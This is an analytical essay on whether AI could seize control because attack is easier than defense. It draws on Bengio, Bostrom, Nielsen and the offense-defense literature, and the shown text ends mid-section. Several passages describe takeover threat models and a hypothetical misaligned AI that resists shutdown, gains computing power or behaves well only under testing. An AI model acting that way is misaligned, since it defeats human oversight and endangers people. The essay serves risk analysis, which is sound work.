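# Could humans fail to stop AI from taking control because harm is easier than protection? The arguments for and against

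## What does the argument say, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

One argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe starts from the premise that causing harm is often easier than preventing or repairing it. If advanced AI widens that gap, people might be unable to stop a hostile AI system, or a person using one, from taking control of humanity's future. The argument requires an AI system that is good enough at a few kinds of destruction for which no adequate defense exists, but the system need not surpass people at everything.

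The standard example is a biological weapon. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio uses it to answer the hope that if everyone had a powerful AI system, the good systems would beat the bad ones because most people are good. He argues that outnumbering the bad systems may not be enough, since a hostile system could pick whichever weapon most favors the attacker. An attacker can develop a pathogen in secret and release it all at once, and infections then multiply while the defenders are still looking for a cure. Bengio says armies have mostly avoided such weapons because a pathogen mutates and can infect the side that released it. That risk would not deter an AI system that aimed to eliminate humanity.

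The case is hypothetical, but the general argument has the same shape. It comes down to four premises:

1. AI makes some grave harms cheaper to cause than to prevent or repair.
2. Some person or AI system will try to cause them.
3. Defenders cannot make up the difference with resources, rules or better-behaved AI.
4. The harm, or the threat of it, moves control from people to AI.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. People have lived for decades with something like the first premise being true without the other three. In a comment on *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, an online essay on AI and the history of war, one reader pointed out that the technology to make the planet unfit for civilization already exists, and that the defense has consisted of persuading people not to use it.

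*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, analyzes a shorter version of the argument with two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Nearly all the difficulty is in the second premise. The four premises divide it into claims that can be tested separately against evidence.

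### Three senses of "easier"

The comparison in premise 1 is usually called the offense-defense balance, meaning the resources needed to attack successfully relative to those needed to defend successfully. A field is offense-dominant if attacking takes fewer resources and defense-dominant if defending does. But people who say that attack is "easier" may mean any of three things.

One reason harm can be easier than protection is that breaking something takes less effort than building it. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the related point that exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination and planning than a comprehensive defense. *You Don't Understand the Offense Defense Balance Pt 1* quotes a passage in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sees a similar asymmetry in biology. The essay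 replies that starting a pandemic becomes much harder where everyone has ready access to vaccines and treatments.

Another reason harm can be easier than protection is that the defender must guard every way in, while the attacker needs only one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) overstates this for computer security when it says that defenders "must craft a perfectly secure system". Competent defenders rely on defense in depth, which puts several imperfect protections in sequence so that an attack must get through all of them. A company that divides up its network and keeps backups offline can survive an intrusion. An attacker who has to stay hidden through a long operation also faces a similar problem, because one slip may expose the whole operation.

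The last is constraint, meaning that the attacker ignores legal and moral limits. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* calls this a fundamental asymmetry, since AI systems working for the defense must obey the law and hostile ones need not. The post combines this with the point about coverage, that defenders lose if a hostile system wins in any single domain that is sufficient for taking over, even if they succeed everywhere else.

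These advantages can favor different sides within the same field. A software company can copy a security fix to millions of machines for almost nothing, which favors the defense on cost, but attackers still have the advantage on coverage because some owners never install the fix. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments from the literature that defense has the advantage in cyberspace and nine that offense does, and does not try to decide between them. New evidence often could favor either side too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that new AI models abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Which side benefits depends on who finds the vulnerabilities first and how quickly anyone repairs them.

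So the claim that "AI favors offense" is too vague to test by itself. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that the balance is specific to a pair of opponents and, in the standard case, a particular territory, rather than a property of the world as a whole. The essay also points out that premise 1 is easier to satisfy if an attacker can seize power permanently, because the attacker then needs the advantage only for a while. Defenders who would have caught up in ten years may never get the chance.

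### Two routes, and who ends up in control

Premise 2 can come true through misuse or through misaligned AI. Misuse is when a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm. A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) describes both. Misuse is the simpler of the two. People who would like to kill on a vast scale are rare, and most of them now lack the means. Once a recipe for a sufficiently dangerous AI system is widely available, one or a few of them are enough to do it. Today's safeguards, the measures meant to stop an AI system from doing or assisting harm, would not reliably stop them. Casper and colleagues say that developers are distributing models that beat PhD-level experts on some biological and chemical benchmarks, with safeguards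 that users can consistently get around. The problem is worse for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because nobody can recall them.

On the misaligned route, nobody has to intend harm. A system with an ordinary goal may adopt subgoals, such as gaining computing power or avoiding shutdown, because they help with almost any goal. In Bengio's example, people ask an AI system to fix climate change, and it designs a virus to kill most of humanity because humans are the main obstacle. Bengio admits that this process is less well understood than how people become bad actors.

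The two routes differ most at premise 4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It concentrates on "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, rather than "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that they no longer exercise control. It names three conditions for the active kind: AI systems must have sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a setting that gives them the access to do so. Takeover is the extreme case of loss of control, in which AI systems hold decisive power over humanity's future.

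A terrorist who uses an AI model to make a pathogen could kill millions of people without giving the model any control over the world. Power would go to a person or to nobody, unless the terrorist deliberately released an AI system to act on its own or lost control of one that then kept operating. Bengio and colleagues list malice and a belief that less human control would be good as possible motives for a deliberate release.

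With misaligned AI, the attacker is also the party that stands to gain power, which narrows the gap between premise 3 and premise 4 but does not close it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that people have leverage over an AI system that still needs human labor, chips and electricity, so the step from doing harm to holding power needs its own argument.

A broader definition would make premise 4 much easier to meet. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, an attack that ruins the food supply is enough for people to lose control, even if no AI system gains it. The definition is a sensible way to think about what people stand to lose, but an argument that used it would show only that AI can wreck things people depend on. It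 would not show that AI could end up in charge, which is the claim at issue here.

### Bengio's formula for catastrophic risk

A formula from 2023 helps to show where the asymmetry does its work. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asks readers to put probabilities on four statements, all on the assumption that society makes no relevant structural change to its regulations:

- PA is the probability that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI system, one that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
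- PB is the probability, given A, that someone will intentionally instruct such a system to do something catastrophic. This is misuse.
- PC is the probability, given A, that someone will instruct such a system in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong goal of self-preservation.
- PD is the probability, given A and at least one of B and C, that existing defensive measures will protect people from catastrophe.

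The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The product (1 − PB) × (1 − PC) is the chance that neither kind of dangerous instruction occurs, so the middle factor is the chance that at least one does. The last factor is the chance that the defenses fail.

If PA to PD are 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, values chosen only for illustration, the middle factor is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44 and the risk is 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.2 = 0.044, or 4.4%. With the other three values fixed, the risk halves to 2.2% if PD is 0.9 and rises to 11% if PD is 0.5. With no working defenses it reaches 22%, the maximum for those three values. When defenses are already fairly good, a small disagreement about them matters a great deal, because raising PD from 0.8 to 0.9 reduces the risk as much as halving the chance that anyone can build the system at all.

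The asymmetry argument is mainly an argument that PD is low. Under premise 1, defense takes more resources than attack, and under premise 3, the defenders lack the extra resources. Premise 2 corresponds to PB and PC. The formula has no term for premise 4 because it covers only the risk of catastrophe. Estimating the risk of takeover requires multiplying by the probability that the catastrophe leaves AI in control. If that were one half, 4.4% would become 2.2%.

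The formula also treats B and C as independent once A is true, although cheap and wide access would make both more likely. This matters little, because with the values above the risk would be 3% if misuse occurred only in worlds that also had misaligned AI, and 5% if the two never occurred together. Using a single PD for both routes is a more serious weakness, since the same defenses might stop a lone terrorist but fail against a superhuman system. PD also has to cover every attempt, and repeated attacks can wear down defenses that usually hold.

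Bengio also says that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the risk by almost as much. In the example, dividing PB and PC by 1,000 lowers the risk by a factor of about 880. This supports limiting who can use the most powerful systems, provided the limits work.

The deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun would presumably give PD a high value. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to reconstruct the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. In its reconstruction, LeCun holds that technological breakthroughs have always brought countermeasures, that AI advances spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and that personal AI assistants will block hostile AI the way a filter blocks spam. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, an outspoken pessimist, replies in effect that an existential failure allows no second chance, and that permanent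 safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more.

Neither LeCun's case nor Yampolskiy's settles the number. LeCun's history consists of harms that people survived and learned from, and whether they could do the same here is in doubt. Yampolskiy's standard is stricter than safety requires, since layered defenses can tolerate bugs as long as the layers do not all fail together. Bengio takes a middle position. He argues that safe AI systems could help defend against rogue ones, but people first have to know how to build them, and even then they would be no "silver bullet". The most developed form of the hopeful view is Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that people can match any strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence and so keep a share of influence in line with their resources.

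PD also includes only existing defenses. Defensive acceleration, the policy of developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, is meant to change PD's current value.

### "Could be unable" and "probably will be"

The four premises can support the weak conclusion that humans could be unable to prevent a takeover, or the strong conclusion that they probably will be unable to prevent one.

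Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* defends the weak conclusion. It argues that AI systems could successfully attack the combined forces of the entire world, where success means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. Karnofsky sets aside whether any AI system would attack, so the essay does not settle premise 2. Bengio similarly claimed in 2023 that people could build a rogue AI once they know how to build superintelligence, but granted that this does not mean anyone will.

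*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) judges that a superintelligent AI would probably be misaligned and that people would have little chance of protecting themselves against it. It still denies that this makes catastrophe inevitable. People might be able to impose sanctions that the AI takes seriously, rival AIs might compete for what people produce, or the AI might have a long-term stake in humanity's future.

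Yampolskiy comes closest to the strong conclusion, calling the control of superintelligence effectively unsolvable in the long run. Strictly, even his claim is only that nobody can *guarantee* permanent safety. Concluding that humans will probably lose control requires a further claim about how soon systems without a guarantee fail. LeCun considers the catastrophic risks overstated and manageable. Many researchers seem to fall between the two. Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put 5% on AI causing extinction-level harm, which is far from what someone would estimate if they rejected the weak conclusion or accepted the strong one.

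Differences in values explain little of this spread. Of the root disagreements about existential risk that Koçak and colleagues identified in their podcast interviews, 40% concerned causes and effects, 26% concerned forecasts and only 11% concerned what is good or bad. Podcast guests are hardly a representative sample, and language models classified the disagreements, but the pattern fits LeCun and Yampolskiy. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how gradually dangerous capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

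## Why might one successful attack outweigh many successful defenses?

If people cannot recover from a failure, an attacker has to succeed only once, no matter how many attacks people have already stopped. A simple probability model shows the few numbers that determine how much this helps the attacker.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, so the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

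1 − (1 − p)^n

If a defense stops an average of 999 attempts out of 1,000, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 1,000 attempts, and a chance of over 99% in 5,000. To keep the chance down to 1% over 1,000 attempts, the defense could let through only about one attempt in 100,000.

The attempts can come from one persistent attacker or from a thousand people who try once each. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), notes that when many actors could each take some step on their own, the probability that somebody takes it approaches 1 as their number grows. This applies to well-meaning people too. If enough scientists can each choose whether to publish a weapon design, the one with the worst judgment may decide for everyone. AI could raise p by making each attempt more skillful, and it could raise n because running many copies of software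 costs little.

The 63% figure is alarming only if a successful attack is final. Most successful attacks do limited damage, and a hospital that stops 999 intrusions but loses a week of work to the thousandth has still benefited from its defenses. One successful attack outweighs all the failed ones when it removes the chance to defend again, as extinction or a permanent takeover would.

### Getting caught, and attacks that never work

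The model also assumes that an attacker can keep trying forever. Suppose instead that each failed attempt ends the campaign with probability d, because the police arrest the attacker or the operators shut down the AI system. An attempt can succeed, with probability p, or fail and end the campaign, with probability (1 − p)d. Otherwise the attacker tries again under the same conditions. The chance that the campaign ever succeeds is then

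p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and half of all failures end the campaign, the attacker has about a 0.2% chance of ever succeeding, no matter how many times it is willing to try. That chance rises to 9% if only one failure in 100 ends the campaign, and to 50% if only one in 1,000 does. So a persistent attacker will probably fail as long as each attempt is much more likely to end the campaign than to succeed.

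This works much less well against many separate attackers. If 1,000 attackers each have a 0.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86%, up from the original 63%, because each makes about two attempts before getting caught. Defenders do better if catching one attacker shows them how to stop the rest. Copies of a single AI model could be stopped this way, since evidence against one copy is evidence against all of them, and a company that controls the model can withdraw it everywhere.

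Another weak point is the assumption that p is known. Suppose a method of attack has a 90% chance of being impossible and a 10% chance of being workable, and that each attempt has a 1% chance of success if it is workable. The average chance per attempt is still 0.001, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is only about 10%, because repeating an impossible attack achieves nothing. Treating doubt about whether an attack is possible as a small risk on every attempt exaggerates the danger.

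### Layers that fail together

Defenders can also reduce p by adding layers. Three independent layers that each miss one attack in ten let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all attacks, which is the figure used above. A fourth independent layer of the same quality reduces p to 0.0001 and the 63% to about 10%. The attacker would then need ten times as many attempts to get back to 63%. Each such layer adds to the defender's work but multiplies the number of attempts the attacker needs, which is probably the best general reply to the claim that the attacker needs to succeed only once.

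*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this reasoning to alignment. It favors combining several protections because no single technique guarantees enough safety, whereas researchers have often looked for a single solution to the alignment problem. It compares AI with nuclear power, where operators rely on monitoring and emergency plans as well as reliable reactors. According to the paper, OpenAI lists defense in depth as a core principle, and the researcher Neel Nanda sees interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, as one layer of protection among several.

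The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose there is a 2% chance that something defeats all of them at once. Then p is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, which is 21 times as high as before. Adding the fourth layer now reduces p only from 2.10% to 2.01%, so the defender would gain far more by finding out what the layers have in common.

AI safeguards could share weaknesses. Three monitoring programs built on the same AI model may all miss the same trick. A system that can tell when it is being tested might behave well in every test. An attacker with one stolen administrator's password could switch off protections that seem separate.

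How much damage a shared weakness does over many attempts depends on whether the risk recurs with each attempt or is fixed from the start. If each attempt carries a new 2% risk, an attacker reaches a 63% chance of success after about 47 attempts instead of 1,000. If there is instead a 2% chance that the defenses contain a permanent flaw, four layers facing 1,000 attempts have about an 11% chance of failing, compared with 10% without that risk. The increase is small because in the other 98% of cases there is no shared flaw to find, and repeated attempts don't create one. These figures are only illustrations, and nobody has good estimates of either kind of risk for AI safeguards.

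### Weakest links and best shots

So far the defender has been a single party, but many people have to cooperate to protect the world from AI. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished several ways individual efforts can combine into a public good, which benefits everyone once it exists. Economists had usually assumed that the efforts simply add up. Under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, the amount everyone gets equals the smallest contribution (X = min xᵢ in Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to the paper). In the usual example, each landowner on a low-lying island builds one stretch of the sea wall, and the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and everyone uses the best one.

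Having more tries helps whichever side needs only one success. If 20 AI developers each have a 99% chance of keeping their systems safe, the chance that all of them do is only 82%, which leaves an attacker an 18% chance that at least one fails. But defenders benefit in the same way when they need only one good idea. If 20 laboratories each have a 10% chance of inventing a defense that works, the chance that at least one does is 88%.

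AI safety involves both weakest-link and best-shot problems. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) says that people would have to align all superintelligent systems, ever, which makes alignment a weakest-link good. Discovering *how* to align a system is closer to a best-shot good, because one laboratory can publish a method that everyone can use, but getting everyone to use it is a weakest-link problem. The weakest link is less dangerous if the developers with the worst safeguards have the least capable systems, or if society has good defenses against what those systems can do.

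Theory predicts that free riding, or leaving the effort to others, should be rarest with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that strongly confirmed this. On the island, a landowner has reason not to free ride because the neighbors' higher walls can't make up for a low one. This seems encouraging for AI safety only if all the landowners want to keep the sea out. Someone who wants the flood has every reason to leave a gap, and under premise 2 of the argument, such people or systems exist.

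### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's paper extends the problem from attacks to inventions. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Once a ball is drawn, people cannot put it back. Under the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make it extremely likely that civilization is devastated, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

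That condition has three features: states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world cannot reliably solve its coordination problems, and people have very diverse motives. Some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means an event at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world economic output falling by more than half for over a decade. The hypothesis therefore covers harm but not who holds power afterwards.

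In Bostrom's main thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in the 1930s that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard cannot keep the secret, because persuading colleagues to stay silent means telling them why, and other physicists would make the same discovery anyway. A government could close physics departments or confiscate glass, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed. A real bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but Bostrom points out that nobody knew this in advance.

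How easy a weapon has to be depends on how much one use destroys. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, civilization might well survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years, since only one team would have to succeed. "Easy nukes" is the standard case of the first of his four types of vulnerability:

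- **Type 1:** individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction.
- **Type 2a:** powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it, for example because whoever strikes first wins a nuclear war.
- **Type 2b:** a great many actors each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up, as in a much worse version of global warming.
- **Type 0:** a technology has a hidden danger, and well-meaning people cause a disaster by using it.

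A terrorist's misuse of AI would be Type 1. Bostrom places the race to build superintelligence under Type 2a, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

Every remedy has drawbacks. Bostrom thinks that stopping technological development altogether would itself be a catastrophe, although he favors slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Changing people's motives would do little against Type 1. He estimates that halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual would cut that risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a disaster would take one such person or many thousands. If that uncertainty covers three to six powers of ten, halving the group reduces its size by only about a third of one power.

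Bostrom therefore turns to preventive policing and global governance. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI software looks for suspicious behavior, and human officers decide whether to send the police. He calculates that this would cost around $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output. The political harm could be enormous. Bostrom acknowledges that the system could protect despots from rebellion, and that whoever captured a world government might never give up power. Waiting for clear evidence of a black ball is also risky, because the warning might come only days or hours before the attack. He does not say whether the protection would justify the risks, and he regards the hypothesis as an open question.

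A commenter on *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, an online discussion, objected that the urn metaphor makes disaster look inevitable, since anyone who keeps drawing will eventually reach a black ball. The commenter added that Bostrom does not say this. The objection is a good one, because a black ball can be in the urn without anybody ever drawing it. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) takes the hypothesis very seriously but makes a related point. The number of possible technologies grows so fast that people will never invent most of them, so it matters which ones they look for.

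The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that invention is not like a random draw. New technologies build on existing ones, so researchers could map where the dangerous ones lie and avoid them. That would help, but experts miss things even in fields they know well. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would stay inert.

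Ćirković also argues that mass surveillance might enlarge the apocalyptic residual, the group it is supposed to catch, because totalitarian rule radicalizes some of its victims. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards kill her father. The novel is weak evidence for this effect, but the possibility is a problem for Bostrom's remedy, because even a slightly larger residual could matter if the surveillance ever failed.

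Other critics think protective technology such as vaccines and better masks could provide enough protection without surveillance. A reader of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* defended Bostrom by pointing out that he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use of a biological technology could kill billions. Bostrom's own summary makes the somewhat broader claim that a *general* ability to deal with Type 1 inventions would require surveillance everywhere. That still allows for narrower protections against particular threats, which he recommends as a place to start.

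Very destructive acts have also remained rare, although the means have long existed. Either they are harder than they look, the people who want to commit them are less competent than Bostrom fears, or existing prevention works better than he assumes. Only the last explanation would necessarily be reassuring about AI, because a capable AI system could make the acts easier and supply the missing competence.

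### Recipes that survive alignment

Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", his phrase for simple, cheap instructions that could end humanity or come close to it. In his 2023 notes on superintelligence, he asks whether an all-knowing oracle could tell a bright teenager how to build a device that destroys the world, with $10,000 and a month's work, and without arousing suspicion. The answer depends on physics and existing technology, and AI is relevant only because it might find that answer.

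Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, responds to the objection that such a recipe would already have been carried out by accident. He answers that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter have occurred by chance, while someone who understands the chemistry can search directly for the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there. But a little oxygen and a strong spark could ignite the magnesium, which burns hot enough to release more oxygen from the carbon dioxide, and the fire could spread across the planet. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect this until they had learned a lot of chemistry. The example shows that a world can be vulnerable without its inhabitants knowing it, but it gives no reason to think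 that Earth is such a world.

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the danger would remain even if developers learned to align AI systems, because militaries, criminals and people with different ideas about safety would remove the safeguards or build versions without them. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group, in which a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open-weight model much more helpful with pandemic agents. He thinks alignment could even make things worse, because it makes AI a better product and so attracts money that speeds up the discovery of dangerous technologies. He treats takeover by a rogue AI as one case of the broader problem of too much destructive power in too many hands.

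According to Nielsen, people are relying on four hopes: that no recipes for ruin exist, that AI cannot find them, that safeguards will keep people from learning them, and that nobody able to use one will want to. He strongly doubts all four, but only one has to hold to prevent ruin. If each had an even chance of failing, independently of the others, all four would fail only about 6% of the time. The last two are the least reliable, because they have to hold for every system and every user.

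Nielsen thinks the best skeptical reply is that people will deal with problems as they appear, for instance by controlling DNA synthesis equipment and using AI for defense. The Montreal Protocol dealt with damage to the ozone layer this way. Nielsen accepts that this approach usually works, but doubts that institutions can keep up with superintelligence. In a postscript, he considers another reply. Someone in 5000 BCE who heard that individuals would one day have 1,000 times as much destructive power would probably have predicted ruin, and would not have foreseen the rule of law or democracy. Nielsen answers that nobody should take equally fast improvement for granted this time.

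Readers have also objected that an aligned AI system could recognize dangerous technologies early and decline to develop them. This objection is serious if a few careful developers stay well ahead, but weak if anyone can soon build a comparable system. Another objection is that AI systems could take over without any cheap recipe, by running so much of the economy that they could cut people off from food and power. If so, alignment matters more than Nielsen allows. Neither his recipes nor Bostrom's hypothesis settles whether premise 4 is true.

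### Are there more ways to break a thing than to make it?

Much of this argument relies on the intuition, usually correct, that there are more ways to break a thing than to make it. Ten assembly steps can be put in 3,628,800 different orders, and perhaps only a handful produce a working machine. This is a good reason to expect *random* changes to a complicated system to do harm. But attackers and defenders do not act at random, and the number of ways to break something is a poor guide to how likely it is to break or how many resources it takes to break it.

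A system can have more ways to fail and still be less likely to fail, as a simple error-correcting code shows. If a computer stores a binary digit once, it can be wrong in one way. If it stores three copies and goes by the majority, four of the eight possible patterns give the wrong answer. But if each copy has an independent 1% chance of error, storing three copies cuts the chance of a wrong answer from 1% to 0.03%. This protects less well against a deliberate attacker, who has to change two copies instead of one, while the defender has to store three.

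Counting successful attacks and defenses cannot settle whether deeper understanding tends to produce more good than harm, either. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen says this is an empirical question about our particular universe, and that so far good and harm seem thoroughly mixed. He also asks *how* vulnerable the world is at a given time, rather than whether it is vulnerable, and this depends on institutions as well as physics.

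Nielsen's most useful example is fire. Starting one is far easier than defending against it, and as of 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. People made fire safer by changing building materials, writing fire codes and installing alarms, not by changing matches. These defenses cost far more than a match, but a rich society can afford them. Some of that safety was also luck. Nielsen points out that if the atmosphere contained much more oxygen, fire might have been close to a recipe for ruin.

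## Has new technology usually favored attackers?

Making fire safer took centuries and a lot of money, and it is hard to say whether other dangerous technologies also tend to become safer. Some inventions have helped attackers and others have helped defenders, often only until the other side adapted. The historical record does not show that new technology usually favors attackers. It is also weaker evidence about AI than it first appears, because nearly all past attackers wanted to survive.

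### The balance in the study of war

The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from research on war between states. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that wars become more likely when technology and geography make it easier to seize another state's territory than to hold one's own. A state that arms only to protect itself then frightens its neighbors, and each side has a reason to strike first. Van Evera (1998) argued in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that shifts in the balance greatly affect the risk of war.

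Scholars disagree about whether anyone can measure the balance between offense and defense. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, think that critics exaggerate the difficulty. They divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a $1 million defense, the balance is 3 to 1.

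Judging the offense-defense balance from weapons may work for two particular armies, but Fearon (1997) argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* that it is virtually impossible for a whole era. Several innovations usually arrive together, and nobody knows how to add up their effects. In the nineteenth century, for example, armies became far more mobile, which may have helped attackers, but they also got breech-loading rifles, which may have helped defenders.

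It can also be hard to tell whether a technology favors attackers or just whoever learns to use it first. Tanks are conventionally thought to have favored attackers in the 1930s, yet analysts thought defenders had the advantage in the Cold War standoff between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, when both sides had thousands of tanks. Fearon's explanation is that Germany learned to use tanks well before its opponents did, which gave it more power but did not necessarily make attack easier than defense in general. Similarly, an AI system that worked out how to use a new technology before anyone else could win with it, even if the same technology would favor defenders once everyone understood it.

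Fearon prefers to judge the balance by how wars went, taking short, decisive wars between similar opponents as a sign that offense has the advantage and long, indecisive ones as a sign that defense does. By this test, the balance shifted toward offense after the French Revolution. The median war involving a great power lasted four years between 1648 and 1789, when armies spent much of their time besieging fortresses, but less than ten months between 1815 and 1913. Jervis's theory predicts that wars would become more common after such a shift, but wars between great powers fell from 0.14 a year to 0.04. Fearon suggests that leaders became more cautious because a decisive defeat could now bring down their regimes.

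Other researchers have questioned the link between the offense-defense balance and war. Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, examined railroads, the artillery and small-arms revolution, tanks and nuclear weapons. He concluded that technology occasionally favors one side, but that leaders' beliefs about the balance have little effect on whether they fight. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states do worst when attackers have an intermediate advantage, because deterring an attack is expensive and the wars that do happen are large.

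The argument about AI concerns whether an attack would succeed, not how often states go to war, so it does not depend on this dispute. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that asking which side has the advantage is probably not very useful, since the goal is to help defenders either way. That is reasonable advice for policymakers, but estimating the danger still requires knowing which side has the advantage.

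### Why attackers may gain first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. The question is useful for thinking about AI because much of what AI does scales up things people already do, such as searching software for flaws.

Their main tool is a contest success function, a formula for the attacker's expected success given the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D. A common version is A / (A + D), which *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes as well suited to cybersecurity investment. Under this version, an attacker who invests as much as the defender gets half of what is at stake. Doubling both investments doesn't change the attacker's share, because it depends only on the ratio between them. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*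 (2025) gives a more general form of this property.

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that real contests often behave differently. Suppose a program has N vulnerabilities and the two sides search for them independently, each finding one per unit of effort. A vulnerability is useful to the attacker only if the defender has not found it too, in which case it is called a zero day. The attacker finds A vulnerabilities, and each has a chance of (N − D)/N of having escaped the defender. As long as neither side's effort exceeds N, the attacker can expect this many zero days:

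A × (N − D) / N

If there are ten vulnerabilities, the attacker gets 0.9 zero days when each side invests one unit of effort, 2.5 when each invests five, 0.9 at nine, and none at ten. More searching helps the attacker at first because the two sides rarely find the same vulnerabilities, but at high levels of effort the defender has found nearly all of them.

Their model of an invasion gives a similar result. The attacker can mass troops at a few points on the border, while the defender has to spread out because it does not know where the attack will come. But only so many troops can usefully fit in one place. Suppose there are ten points, each with room for one unit per side, and the attacker loses two units for every defending unit it overcomes. If each side has one unit, 0.8 units break through. With two units each, 1.2 break through; with four, 0.8; and with five, none.

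The Normandy landings of 1944 illustrate this. The Allies used deception to make the German army guard many possible landing sites, then concentrated so many troops on the real ones that Sword Beach became congested. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that Germany could have defended every plausible site more easily if both sides had had much larger armies, and that the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything if both armies had been much smaller.

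This pattern, in which growth helps attackers first and defenders later, will occur if four conditions hold:

- A defender who fully covers one way in can stop almost any attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every way in.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
- The whole attack fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

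Missile defense probably fails the condition that the defender can cover every way in. Suppose an attacker fires A missiles at a ship, the defender spreads D interceptors evenly among them, each interceptor has a chance P of hitting its missile, and each surviving missile has a chance Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is then

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

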